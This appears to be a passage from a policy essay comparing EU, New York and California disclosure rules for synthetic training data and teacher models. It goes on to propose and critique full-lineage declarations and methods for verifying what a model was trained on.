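Rewriting is harder to classify. A developer who has GPT-4o turn protected articles into new ones could call this cleaning, though the result is closer to new text than to metadata. If it counts as synthetic data, the developer must name GPT-4o, but the synthetic data section has no field for the documents in the prompts. The template doesn't settle whether the articles belong elsewhere in the summary. One could argue that they do because the developer used them to make the training text, but the developer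 could reply that it trained only on the new versions.

The European Commission's AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and, since 2 August 2026, can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request information and evaluate models. But the Commission states that the office won't check whether a model was trained on specific content. Someone else is therefore more likely to expose an undisclosed teacher model, such as a company with records of who accessed its model. If the accused developer had placed its model on the EU market, those records would be evidence of a false declaration as well as a breach of terms of service.

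### The confidential documentation form

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a separate form, the *Model Documentation Form*. The code is voluntary, while the template for the public summary is mandatory, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. On the form, a provider ticks a box if it used synthetic data that it made, or had made for it, and that isn't publicly accessible. It must also describe the "models and methods used to generate synthetic data" and the methods and resources it used to annotate data. This description should cover BLIP-2's captions, which the public template seems to exclude.

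The form has no field for a generator's own training data. Regulators see the description of the generators only if the AI Office asks for it, and they must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model get the ticked box but not the description, so they can learn that the provider used a generator but not which one. The provider must also give them a general account of how it processed its data. The form's examples of processing include translating text into another language and back, which can launder a document, but the provider doesn't have to list the documents.

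### Counting the compute behind synthetic data

Under the AI Act, a model that took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties to assess and reduce the risks. In guidelines from July 2025, which aren't binding on providers, the European Commission counts compute spent on generating synthetic data towards this threshold if the data isn't publicly accessible. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count, because such data may be impossible to tell from other public data. For the lower threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP, only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts, so compute spent on generating data is excluded.

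The compute used to train a teacher doesn't count towards its student's total. This exclusion matters much more than the rule on generated text. Suppose that model A uses a trillion parameters for each token it generates. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the 10 billion tokens that A generated for B would add about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP to B's total, or 0.2% of the systemic-risk threshold. If A had generated 100 billion tokens and B's developer had kept only one in ten, the figure would be 2%. Training A might have taken $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the threshold, but none of that would count towards B's total.

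The Commission can still designate B as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities, but a distilled model's compute count won't usually bring it to the Commission's attention. Even if B exceeded the compute threshold, its developer wouldn't have to publish anything more about A.

### New York's deleted clause

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced models, did take the teacher model into account. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than $100 million in compute. It also covered any model made by "knowledge distillation" from one of these, if the new model's final training run cost more than $5 million in compute.

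The law firm Cooley confirms in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that amendments to the act removed the distillation clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, defines a frontier model only by its compute, with the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, but the definition doesn't mention the training of a separate teacher model.

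The old clause would mainly have applied to smaller models that large developers distilled from frontier models, whether their own or someone else's. The law's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, so a small company that distilled a frontier model for $6 million would have been exempt. The definition also required supervised learning, a student smaller than its teacher, and similar or equivalent capabilities. A developer that used a teacher only to supply rewards for reinforcement learning could have argued that this wasn't distillation.

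The original act also didn't require anyone to publish the name of a teacher model or a list of training data. It used distillation to decide which models needed a safety protocol. The amended act requires a public report on each new frontier model, covering such matters as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training data. The largest developers must also include risk assessments. Cooley notes that the new state office in charge of the law can consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could later require developers to disclose teacher models without new legislation.

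### California's yes-or-no question

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post documentation about their training data. The law applies to systems released since 2022, with a few exceptions, such as those made solely for national defence and available only to a federal entity.

Counsel Stack's *California § 3111* reproduces the twelve items the documentation must include. The last is whether the developer used "synthetic data generation". The developer may explain what the synthetic data was for but doesn't have to, and no item specifically requires the generator's name or a description of its training data. Another item covers the "sources or owners of the datasets". "Sources" could be read to include a generator, but the law requires only a high-level summary, so a developer could probably answer that the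 dataset was its own.

AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses "seed data" to create artificial data. This definition fits rewriting well. If a developer has a model rewrite protected articles, the articles are the seed data, but the item on synthetic data doesn't require the developer to identify them. The summary must also cover datasets "used in the development" of the system, which might include the articles, but that requirement is part of a more general one about data used "to train" it. Data that another company used to train a teacher model is even less likely to fall within either phrase.

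AB 2013 doesn't provide for inspections. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a legislative committee expected the law to be enforced through lawsuits under California's Unfair Competition Law. Before suing, someone would need a reason to think that a developer's disclosure was false or incomplete.

### Technical formats

Existing software formats could record more than these laws require. A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe AI models. SPDX 3.0 can link a model to the datasets used to train and test it. CycloneDX can attach a model card, a short standard description, to a machine-learning model and can record a component's ancestors. In either format, a developer could list a teacher or generator as a component and connect it to the student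 or the synthetic corpus.

The formats let developers, or the customers who demand such a file, decide how far back to go. A program can check that every entry has the right structure, but it can't detect from the file alone that a teacher model is missing.

On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, uploaders can fill in a base-model field, which the site uses to link fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions to the original. The field normally records where a model's parameters came from, not which teacher model's outputs it was trained on. The base-model links for the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, for example, lead to Qwen and Llama models but not to R1. The field could still help an inspector check whether two models share a starting point.

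### What developers have disclosed

In its EU summary for the model Muse Spark, Meta (2026) confirms that it used synthetic data generated by "a collection of generative AI models". These models wrote ideal responses and "golden training datasets", and captioned images. Meta mentions the captions even though the template doesn't seem to require it. But its answer doesn't name any of the models or make clear whether they were Meta's own. In the field for unreleased and other models, where the template sometimes calls for a general description of their training data, Meta wrote "See above".

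The summary for Muse Image, also by Meta (2026), is less informative. Where the template requires the generators' names, Meta links to its web page about synthetic data and training data across the company. If Meta used only its own unreleased models, it didn't have to name them in that field, but it still had to give some information about them in the next one. Meta again wrote "See above" there.

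California's law has produced similarly brief answers. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists some proprietary datasets "generated using synthetic distilled data". This is more than the yes or no that the law requires, and a fairly direct admission that a teacher model was involved. But it doesn't identify the teacher, so a reader can't tell whether Inflection distilled one of its own models or a competitor's.

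A truthful answer about a model's origins can also be easy to misread. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) give the same answer. The answer concerns the models' starting parameters. A developer that started with random parameters and trained on an older model's outputs could truthfully write the same sentence, because teacher models belong in the section on synthetic data.

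OpenAI's summaries also cover later releases in the same model's "lifecycle", which the Commission defines as everything the provider does to a model from the start of its main pretraining run. Developers often distil after pretraining, so they may use a new teacher model after publishing the first summary. The provider must then update the summary within six months, or sooner if the new data changes it significantly.

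Independent reviews of the EU summaries have so far been small. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* describes a review of five. Four passed, including the summaries for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, while the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. This pass rate is not a reliable estimate for the industry, because the reviewers could grade only developers that had published something. The grades also cover the whole summary, so they don't show what share of developers fully recorded their teacher models. Microsoft has openly named Phi-4's teacher, so a poor summary doesn't necessarily mean the developer is hiding its teacher. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker, grades summaries from A+ to F and also lists models whose required summary is missing.

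| Instrument | Must synthetic data be mentioned? | Must the generator be named? | Must its sources be described? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Yes, if made by or for the provider to train on directly | Yes, if it is a general-purpose model on the market | Through a link to its summary, where available; otherwise in general terms, if known and needed | AI Office, without checking for specific content |
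| EU documentation form (voluntary code) | Yes, if private and made by or for the provider | The provider must describe the models used, for regulators only | No | AI Office, on request |
| EU compute guidelines | Only as compute towards the systemic-risk threshold, if the data isn't public | No | No | AI Office |
| California AB 2013 | Yes | No | No | Probably courts, if someone sues |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | No | No | State office and attorney general, on other matters |
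| SPDX and CycloneDX | Optional | Optional | Optional | Whoever requests the file |
| Hugging Face base-model field | No | No; it records the starting model | No | Mainly the site's users |

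## Declaring the full lineage of teachers and generators

A reader can follow the links between EU summaries from a model to its generators, and then to the generators behind those, but must stop at the first model without a summary. A full lineage declaration would close that gap by requiring each developer to attach the declaration of every generator it used. Since each attached declaration would include its own attachments, a reader could trace any model back to data that no model had produced.

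Researchers have pieced together partial lineages from public documents. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced 15 model families by hand and found 2,778 links, with some ancestors nine steps from the finished model. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) had an AI agent trace four models and recovered 1,060 links that passed a second check by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both groups could find only what somebody had published, and Adhikesaven and colleagues treat their count as a minimum.

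### What the declaration would contain

In both projects, the lineage is a graph whose nodes are mainly datasets and models. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first helped make the second, and a label on the arrow gives the kind of help. Hong and colleagues use 13 labels, with separate ones for a model that writes data, one that annotates it, one that filters it and one that ranks answers during training.

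An inspector enforcing a data rule would need more than labels. For each dataset, the declaration would have to contain:

- a hash of the exact contents, which is a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters one character;
- the sources, with their licences and dates of collection;
- the exact version of every model that wrote, rewrote, captioned, graded or selected any of the data;
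- the prompts and settings for those models, including any documents that people put into the prompts.

For each model, the declaration would list the starting parameters, every training dataset, and every teacher that supplied probabilities or rewards. It would also have to list the documents included in prompts, or it would miss laundering by rewriting.

The exact version matters because model names are often ambiguous. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that working out which release a document referred to was harder than extracting the information. "Olmo 3 32B", for example, can refer to several Ai2 models.

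*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data with differential privacy, recommends recording where each synthetic dataset came from and how it was made. The privacy guarantee for one synthetic dataset doesn't cover other uses of the same private records. If a bank makes a new synthetic dataset from its customers' conversations every month, it has to keep track of every dataset to know how much privacy the customers have left.

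### Tracing a model back to its sources

Given such declarations, an inspector could trace a model like this:

1. Start a list of items to trace, with the model under inspection as the only entry.
2. Take an item off the list, get its declaration, and check that the hashes match the files.
3. Add an arrow to the graph for every dataset, starting model, teacher and generator in the declaration, and for every document that went into a prompt.
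4. Compare these with the prohibited data. If one matches, record the path from it to the model under inspection.
5. Put each new item on the list, unless a stopping rule applies or the graph already contains it.
6. If an item has no declaration, mark it "unknown".
7. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

Step 5 prevents the search from looping, which can happen when a developer trains a model on its own output, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B.

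For model C, the search starts with a declaration that lists 998 billion tokens of permitted text and 2 billion that B wrote. B's declaration lists 90 billion permitted tokens and 10 billion from A, and A's lists permitted text and D. D is on the prohibited list, so the inspector records the path

$$D\to A\to S\to B\to S'\to C$$

where $S$ is the text that A wrote for B and $S'$ the text that B wrote for C. If the rule prohibits A's outputs and not D, the match comes at $S$ and the inspector can stop there. If A's developer has declared nothing, the search ends at A with the result "unknown", which an inspector shouldn't report as "clean".

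Step 4 is harder than it looks because a hash finds only exact copies, and a dataset can contain prohibited material under another name. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 83 popular fine-tuning datasets, covering 430 datasets in all. One of them, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. Its makers hadn't included the benchmark, but the problems had come in through other datasets. An inspector therefore has to search the contents of datasets as well as their names.

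The same group also deleted any arrow from a source released after the dataset supposedly made from it. This check would have removed most of the models that the American agencies listed as sources for DeepSeek's R1, if the agencies meant the original release.

Even a careful developer can miss part of a dataset's lineage. To avoid the restrictions in Meta's Llama licence when building OLMo 3, Ai2 recreated several published datasets using Qwen instead of Llama, and removed Llama's output from another. But Hong and colleagues found that OLMo 3's fine-tuning data included prompts from the OpenThoughts3 dataset, some of which came from another dataset, Big-Math, where Llama 3.1 had rewritten them. This finding does not settle whether Ai2 breached the licence.

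The main paper on DR Tulu, a research model, attributes the model's training data to OpenAI's models. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that some of the data came from a tool whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. The default doesn't prove that anyone ran the tool with Claude, but a declaration with exact versions would show which model was used. The researchers also report that several of the links in their graphs were unknown to the developers.

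### Where to stop

Hong and colleagues stopped tracing a model's lineage when they reached a website, a commercial interface, an unknown source or another general-purpose model. This made sense for research because they could join one model's map to another's. A legal rule with the same stopping points would be useless against laundering, which works by putting another model between the prohibited data and the final model. Their map of Alpaca, an early imitator of OpenAI's models, has only six nodes and was the only one of the 15 without an unnamed source. It probably looks complete because the tracing stopped so soon.

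A legislator might exempt any generator that supplied less than, say, 1% of a model's training tokens. C's developer could then omit B, which supplied 0.2%, and readers of C's declaration would not learn that A existed. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would require the developer to declare B but not A, whose nominal share is 0.02%.

Even 0.02% of a trillion tokens is 200 million, not much less than the 250 million in D. C's developer could also halve the percentage by adding another trillion tokens of permitted text, without removing any of B's. The percentage also doesn't reflect when the model sees the text. If C's developer saves B's 2 billion tokens for the final fine-tuning, they may be everything C trains on at that stage. Small fine-tuning sets can have a large effect, as the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 showed. A threshold could reasonably spare developers from listing thousands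 of small, permitted websites, but it shouldn't apply to generators.

**Depth.** If developers only had to go back two models, C's declaration would cover B and A, and D would appear in A's list of training data. A launderer would therefore add a fourth model, so that the declaration no longer reached A. The extra model would lower scores only slightly, at least for memorised answers, since the fifth student in Mansurov's chain scored only 2.5 points lower than the first. A depth limit would also save honest developers less work than one might expect, since mathematics datasets in *Tracing the Roots* had an average depth of about three, and general ones about one.

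**Date.** *Tracing the Roots* stops tracing at datasets released before 2020, when language models rarely wrote text that anyone would train on. This cut-off works fairly well for generators, but it could miss D if D is, for example, a collection of pirated novels from 2005. A sensible rule would let developers stop looking for a generator behind old data but still require them to list the data.

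**Type of use.** Whether to exempt a kind of generator depends on the purpose of the rule:

| What the model did | What it can pass on | Where an exemption would do the most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote or rewrote text | Facts, wording, skills and traits | Under every rule |
| Captioned images | The skill of describing, and very little of any picture it learned from | Under a rule against any benefit from the captioner's training data |
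| Graded or selected data | Preferences, and a judgment of which answers are right | Under rules on hazardous knowledge or misaligned teachers |
| Supplied rewards | The same, applied to the student's own attempts | Under the same rules |

A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. A million grades could carry about 415 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short novel, and only if someone deliberately used them as a code. Exempting graders from a copyright rule would therefore be fairly safe. But a grader trained on weapons manuals can give higher grades to a student model's suggestions that would work, and reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to repeat them. Exempting graders from a rule on hazardous knowledge could defeat the rule's purpose.

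Nobody can name the model behind every piece of AI-written text on the web. Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude 4 had learned false statements from text written by Claude 3, which the company had accidentally collected from the web. If a developer can overlook its own model's writing, it can't be expected to recognise everyone else's. A strict lineage rule against training on ChatGPT's outputs would also put almost every model trained on recent web pages in breach, so it wouldn't distinguish developers who launder data from those who don't.

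A workable compromise would be to record a web crawl as a single node, with its dates and the label "includes text by unknown models", and not trace its sources any further. The developer would still have to declare sites that it knows consist mainly of AI output, and anything that its own staff or contractors put online. Otherwise it could post A's text on a website, scrape it, and declare only the crawl.

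### Closed teachers and signed statements

B's developer may want to declare A's training data but be unable to find out what it was. If A is a commercial model, customers get its answers but not a list of its sources. Its owner may also update the model without changing the name, so a dataset collected over three months could come from several versions. And if Moonshot and DeepSeek did secretly forward requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a customer who trained on the answers would declare the wrong teacher without knowing it.

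Signed statements could help, because a digital signature lets anyone confirm who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. A's developer could sign a statement that a particular version of A had no training data from a given list of prohibited sources, and include a hash of its complete declaration. B's developer would attach this statement to its own and sign both, and C's developer would do the same with B's. C's developer would never see A's sources, but a regulator could later demand A's full declaration and check that it produces the same hash, so A's developer could not change its account of them without being detected.

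A provider could also sign a receipt for each answer, containing the model version and a hash of the text. B's developer could then show where every synthetic document came from, if it keeps the original wording as well as any cleaned-up version.

A signature makes the signing company answerable for a statement but doesn't guarantee that the statement is true. That may be enough between companies that a court can reach, but it is worth much less between rival states. Some developers also can't get a signed statement. If B's developer used A in breach of A's terms, it is unlikely to ask A's owner for one. Old data is also a problem because its records may be incomplete. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), which audits synthetic speech data and proposes unalterable records for each item, found that some of the upstream records were missing.

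### Proving what a model trained on

An inspector who doesn't trust a declaration has to test it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a procedure for this called proof-of-training-data. The developer hands over the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints $W_0, W_1, \dots$ saved during training. The inspector checks that training on this data, in the stated order, leads from each checkpoint to the next and finally to the finished model.

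The most direct test is to repeat a segment of the training. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the result $\hat W_i$ will never match the declared checkpoint $W_i$ exactly. The inspector accepts the segment if

$$\frac{\lVert\hat W_i-W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert\hat W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert\big)}<\epsilon$$

The inspector compares the gap between the two results with the distance the parameters travelled during the segment. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as training the model, so the inspector can repeat only a few segments.

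A cheaper test uses memorisation. For a training text $x$ and checkpoint $W$, let

$$m(x,W)=\bar\ell_{\text{held out}}(W)-\ell(x,W)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss and $\bar\ell_{\text{held out}}$ is its average loss on texts kept out of training. Choi and colleagues found that $m$ tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on $x$, then slowly declines. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern. Checking 1% of the texts, together with the test of the data order described below, costs about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any segments that the inspector repeats.

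A dishonest developer could still look for an innocent dataset that leads to the same final model. The crudest trick is to claim that training started at the finished parameters. A subtler one is to craft texts that push the parameters in a chosen direction. To block both, Choi and colleagues make the starting parameters and the order of the data depend on the data itself. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the training texts, $H$ is a hash function and $r$ is a number that the developer chooses, the random seed is

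$$s=H\big(H(x_1)\circ H(x_2)\circ\dots\circ H(x_n)\circ r\big)$$

where $\circ$ means joining the strings together. The seed determines both the initialisation and the order. Crafting a harmful text requires knowing what the parameters will be when the model reaches it, but changing even one character reshuffles everything. A developer who trains in stages can compute a new seed for each stage.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. It exposed a record spliced together from two training runs and another with checkpoints invented by interpolation. Checking for memorisation can't reveal undeclared data, the case more relevant to laundering, because the inspector doesn't have the hidden texts. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the parameters changed by a suspiciously large amount, and repeating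 the training for that segment confirmed that the record was false.

The method can miss smaller additions. If C's developer spread B's 2 billion undeclared tokens evenly over the whole run, they would make up 0.2% of each segment, far less than the experiment tested. If the developer instead hid data in 10 of 1,000 segments, an inspector who repeated 20 at random would have an 18% chance of picking at least one of them, though an unusually large movement might reveal the others. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the method can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist in advance, so it can't check a claim about a teacher that only supplied rewards.

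Baker, Kulp and colleagues later suggested two further checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The first is to confirm that the code performs ordinary training steps, because a developer could write a program that appears to train a model while copying in finished parameters. The second is to compare the declared training with the total computing that the developer's chips did.

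All of these checks can verify that a model was trained on its declared corpus, but not which model generated that corpus. If C's developer declares every token of B's text but attributes it to another model with a clean lineage, C still passes every one because the training record is genuine.

### Regenerating the synthetic text

The inspector can check whether the declared generator produced the text by having it generate some of the documents again. First, the developer deposits hashes of the generator's parameters, the code, the settings, and every prompt and random seed. The inspector chooses a random sample of documents to test only after this deposit, because a developer who saw the sample first could look for prompts that happen to produce those documents.

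This works because the randomness in a language model's output comes from a seed. One simple way to choose a token is to use the seed to generate a number between 0 and 1. If the model gives "aspirin" a probability of 55% and "ibuprofen" 30%, a number below 0.55 selects "aspirin" and one between 0.55 and 0.85 selects "ibuprofen". The same probabilities and seed always produce the same choice.

In practice, the probabilities vary slightly, because computers round their calculations and the rounding can depend on the hardware or on what else the machine is processing. If rounding turns 55% into 54.99%, the choice changes only when the random number falls between the two values, which happens once in 10,000 draws. At that rate, about one in ten 1,000-token documents would contain a changed token. When the generator writes freely, everything after the changed token may also differ.

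Two approaches deal with this. In *DiFR* (2025), the inspector feeds the recorded document through the model in one pass instead of having the model write it again, and checks each token against the seed and the model's scores, given the recorded tokens before it. A rounding error then causes one mismatch without affecting the tokens that follow. Alternatively, the developer can remove the variation when it generates the data. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that recomputes tokens affected by rounding, and *Vosti* (2026) describes one with a proof that the same prompt and random state always give the same output. For data that already exists, an inspector has to tolerate some mismatches, but should accept them only where rounding could have changed which token was chosen. If the inspector accepted any change to one token in 1,000, a developer could alter 10 million of A's 10 billion tokens.

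The sample can be small. To have a 95% chance of detecting false labels when they are on a share $f$ of the documents, the inspector needs to test about $3/f$ documents. If each document has 1,000 tokens, A wrote 10 million documents for B. Testing 3,000 of them would probably reveal the problem if 0.1% were falsely labelled, and would take only 0.03% of the computation that A spent on writing the corpus. If only 1,000 of the 10 million were falsely labelled, the inspector would need to test about 30,000, which would take 0.3% of that computation.

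The practical obstacles are more serious than the cost. Few developers keep every seed and prompt, and if they clean or edit the generated text, they must also keep the originals for the test to find a match. If A is a closed model, only its owner can run the test, and the owner may have retired that version. An inspector without the seeds would have to use statistical tests of resemblance, which can produce false matches.

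Prohibited data can also get past a successful regeneration test in three ways. The prompt may have contained text from D, which even a model that never trained on D will repeat if asked. The developer may have generated 20 times as much text as it needed and let an undeclared model choose which 5% to keep, so the inspector also needs the rejected documents, or at least their hashes, and has to repeat the selection. Finally, the generator may have trained on D. Clearing C would therefore take a proof-of-training-data for A, a regeneration test for $S$, a proof for B, a test for $S'$ and a proof for C. Nobody has yet published a trial of such a chain.

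### Is full lineage worth the trouble?

The main argument for full lineage is that C's developer may have no other way of learning about D. Testing B wouldn't necessarily help, because teachers that behave alike can have different effects on their students, as Tang's group found. Full lineage would also make adding an intermediate model pointless, if the declarations are true. And when a widely used dataset later turns out to contain illegal images, as LAION's did, a complete graph would show every model that descends from it.

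Declaring the full lineage takes considerable work, though probably less than the existing maps suggest. Hong and colleagues' graph for OLMo 3 has 681 nodes, and Adhikesaven's group spent many hours trying to make a complete graph by hand for even a single model before giving up. But both groups were reconstructing other people's work from scattered papers, web pages and code. A developer who records its own sources as it goes, and attaches what its suppliers provide, has far less to do.

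A stronger objection is that developers regard their choice of data as a trade secret, and a truthful list could also be evidence against them in a copyright case. Hashes and confidential inspection would protect the secret from competitors, but developers would still have an incentive to lie to the inspector.

Some early links can no longer be checked. Six of the nodes in OLMo 3's map refer to documentation that has disappeared or that nobody could find, such as the site of Freebase, a public database that has shut down. A rule could accept "unknown" for anything made before a certain date and require declarations for anything made later. Developers would then have a reason to claim that new text came from an old model, but regeneration could test such claims.

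Full disclosure also makes the most open developers look worst. OLMo 3's graph has 681 nodes, while Claude 4's has 56, 23 of which are benchmarks. Claude's true ancestry is very unlikely to be that small. Anyone who compared the two graphs without allowing for the difference in disclosure would penalize Ai2 for publishing its sources.

Finally, a breach involving one popular generator would affect many other models. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Qwen models directly shaped 167 of the models and datasets in their graph, and Llama models 157. If recent versions of Qwen learned from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a strict lineage reading would put every developer who used those versions as generators in breach, including those who could not have known. This is a good reason to separate the duty to declare from the penalty. A law could require developers to declare the full lineage of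 every model but penalize only those who knew about the prohibited source or hid it.

One-step declarations, which cover only a model's immediate sources and generators, are less burdensome than full lineage and close to what the EU already requires. They work as well as full lineage if every developer in the chain has to file one, but fail when B is exempt or its developer is in a country without such a rule. Requiring C's developer to attach B's declaration puts some pressure on B's developer, since a generator without a declaration would lose customers.

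Owners of teacher models could also keep searchable records of the models' outputs. An inspector with C's training data could then ask A's owner whether A had written any of it, without relying on C's developer. This would help enforce a ban on A's outputs but not a ban on D, and it wouldn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can run privately. Keeping every output would also create a privacy risk for ordinary customers.

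Whistleblowers can reveal things that no file contains, such as the real reason for choosing a dataset. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but think their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Adobe's use of Midjourney images became known largely through staff messages. A deliberate laundering operation might involve only a few engineers, which would leave fewer people who could report it.

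### Agreements between states

A promise between two governments not to train on certain data would be the hardest case, since neither could rely on the other's word or sue. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) outlined a system for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, and proof-of-training-data builds on it. Under that system, chips would occasionally save copies of the parameters being trained, developers would keep enough records to prove how they produced those parameters, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips in secret.

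Baker and colleagues say the most about synthetic data. Under their proposal, a state would confidentially declare its large-scale uses of AI chips, including models, data and code, and inspectors would check a random sample. For text from public datasets, the developer would point to its place in the dataset. For synthetic data, the developer would provide the program that generated it. They concede in a footnote that someone could design synthetic data maliciously, in which case inspectors might also need to audit the code or data behind it. This would be lineage tracing, although they don't specify how far back to trace.

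Another of its safeguards would help indirectly. Baker and colleagues worry that someone could plant hidden messages in a public dataset, so they suggest allowing only datasets old enough to make this impractically slow. This rule would also exclude most of the recent AI-written text on the web. They note that it would reduce performance, presumably because the model would know less about recent events.

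They also propose that any model used for large-scale generation should have a declared training history. This would cover A only if it generated enough text to count as "large-scale", which in their report means thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Laundering takes far less computation. Suppose a chip performs $10^{14}$ useful operations a second. If A uses a trillion parameters for each token, 1,000 chips could generate its 10 billion tokens in a little over two days. If B has 7 billion parameters, a single chip could generate its 2 billion tokens in a little over three days.

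Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could check a rule that covers 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with a small amount of computing. An agreement that bans D entirely is the stricter kind of rule. C would easily pass a 90% rule, because 99.8% of its tokens come from permitted sources.

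Physical access could make up for some of this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that data centre inspections and similar access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. Inspectors could run regeneration tests on the other state's machines without taking any model or data away.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways of checking a ban on certain kinds of AI research, and notes that if only computing were limited, developers could still progress through better data and algorithms. Training on a stronger model's outputs is one way to get better data. The draft treaty behind that paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on there being few people able to do frontier research, probably thousands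 or tens of thousands, which would make such a ban easier to monitor. Fine-tuning one model on another's answers takes much less skill, so monitoring those researchers would miss many of the people who could do it.
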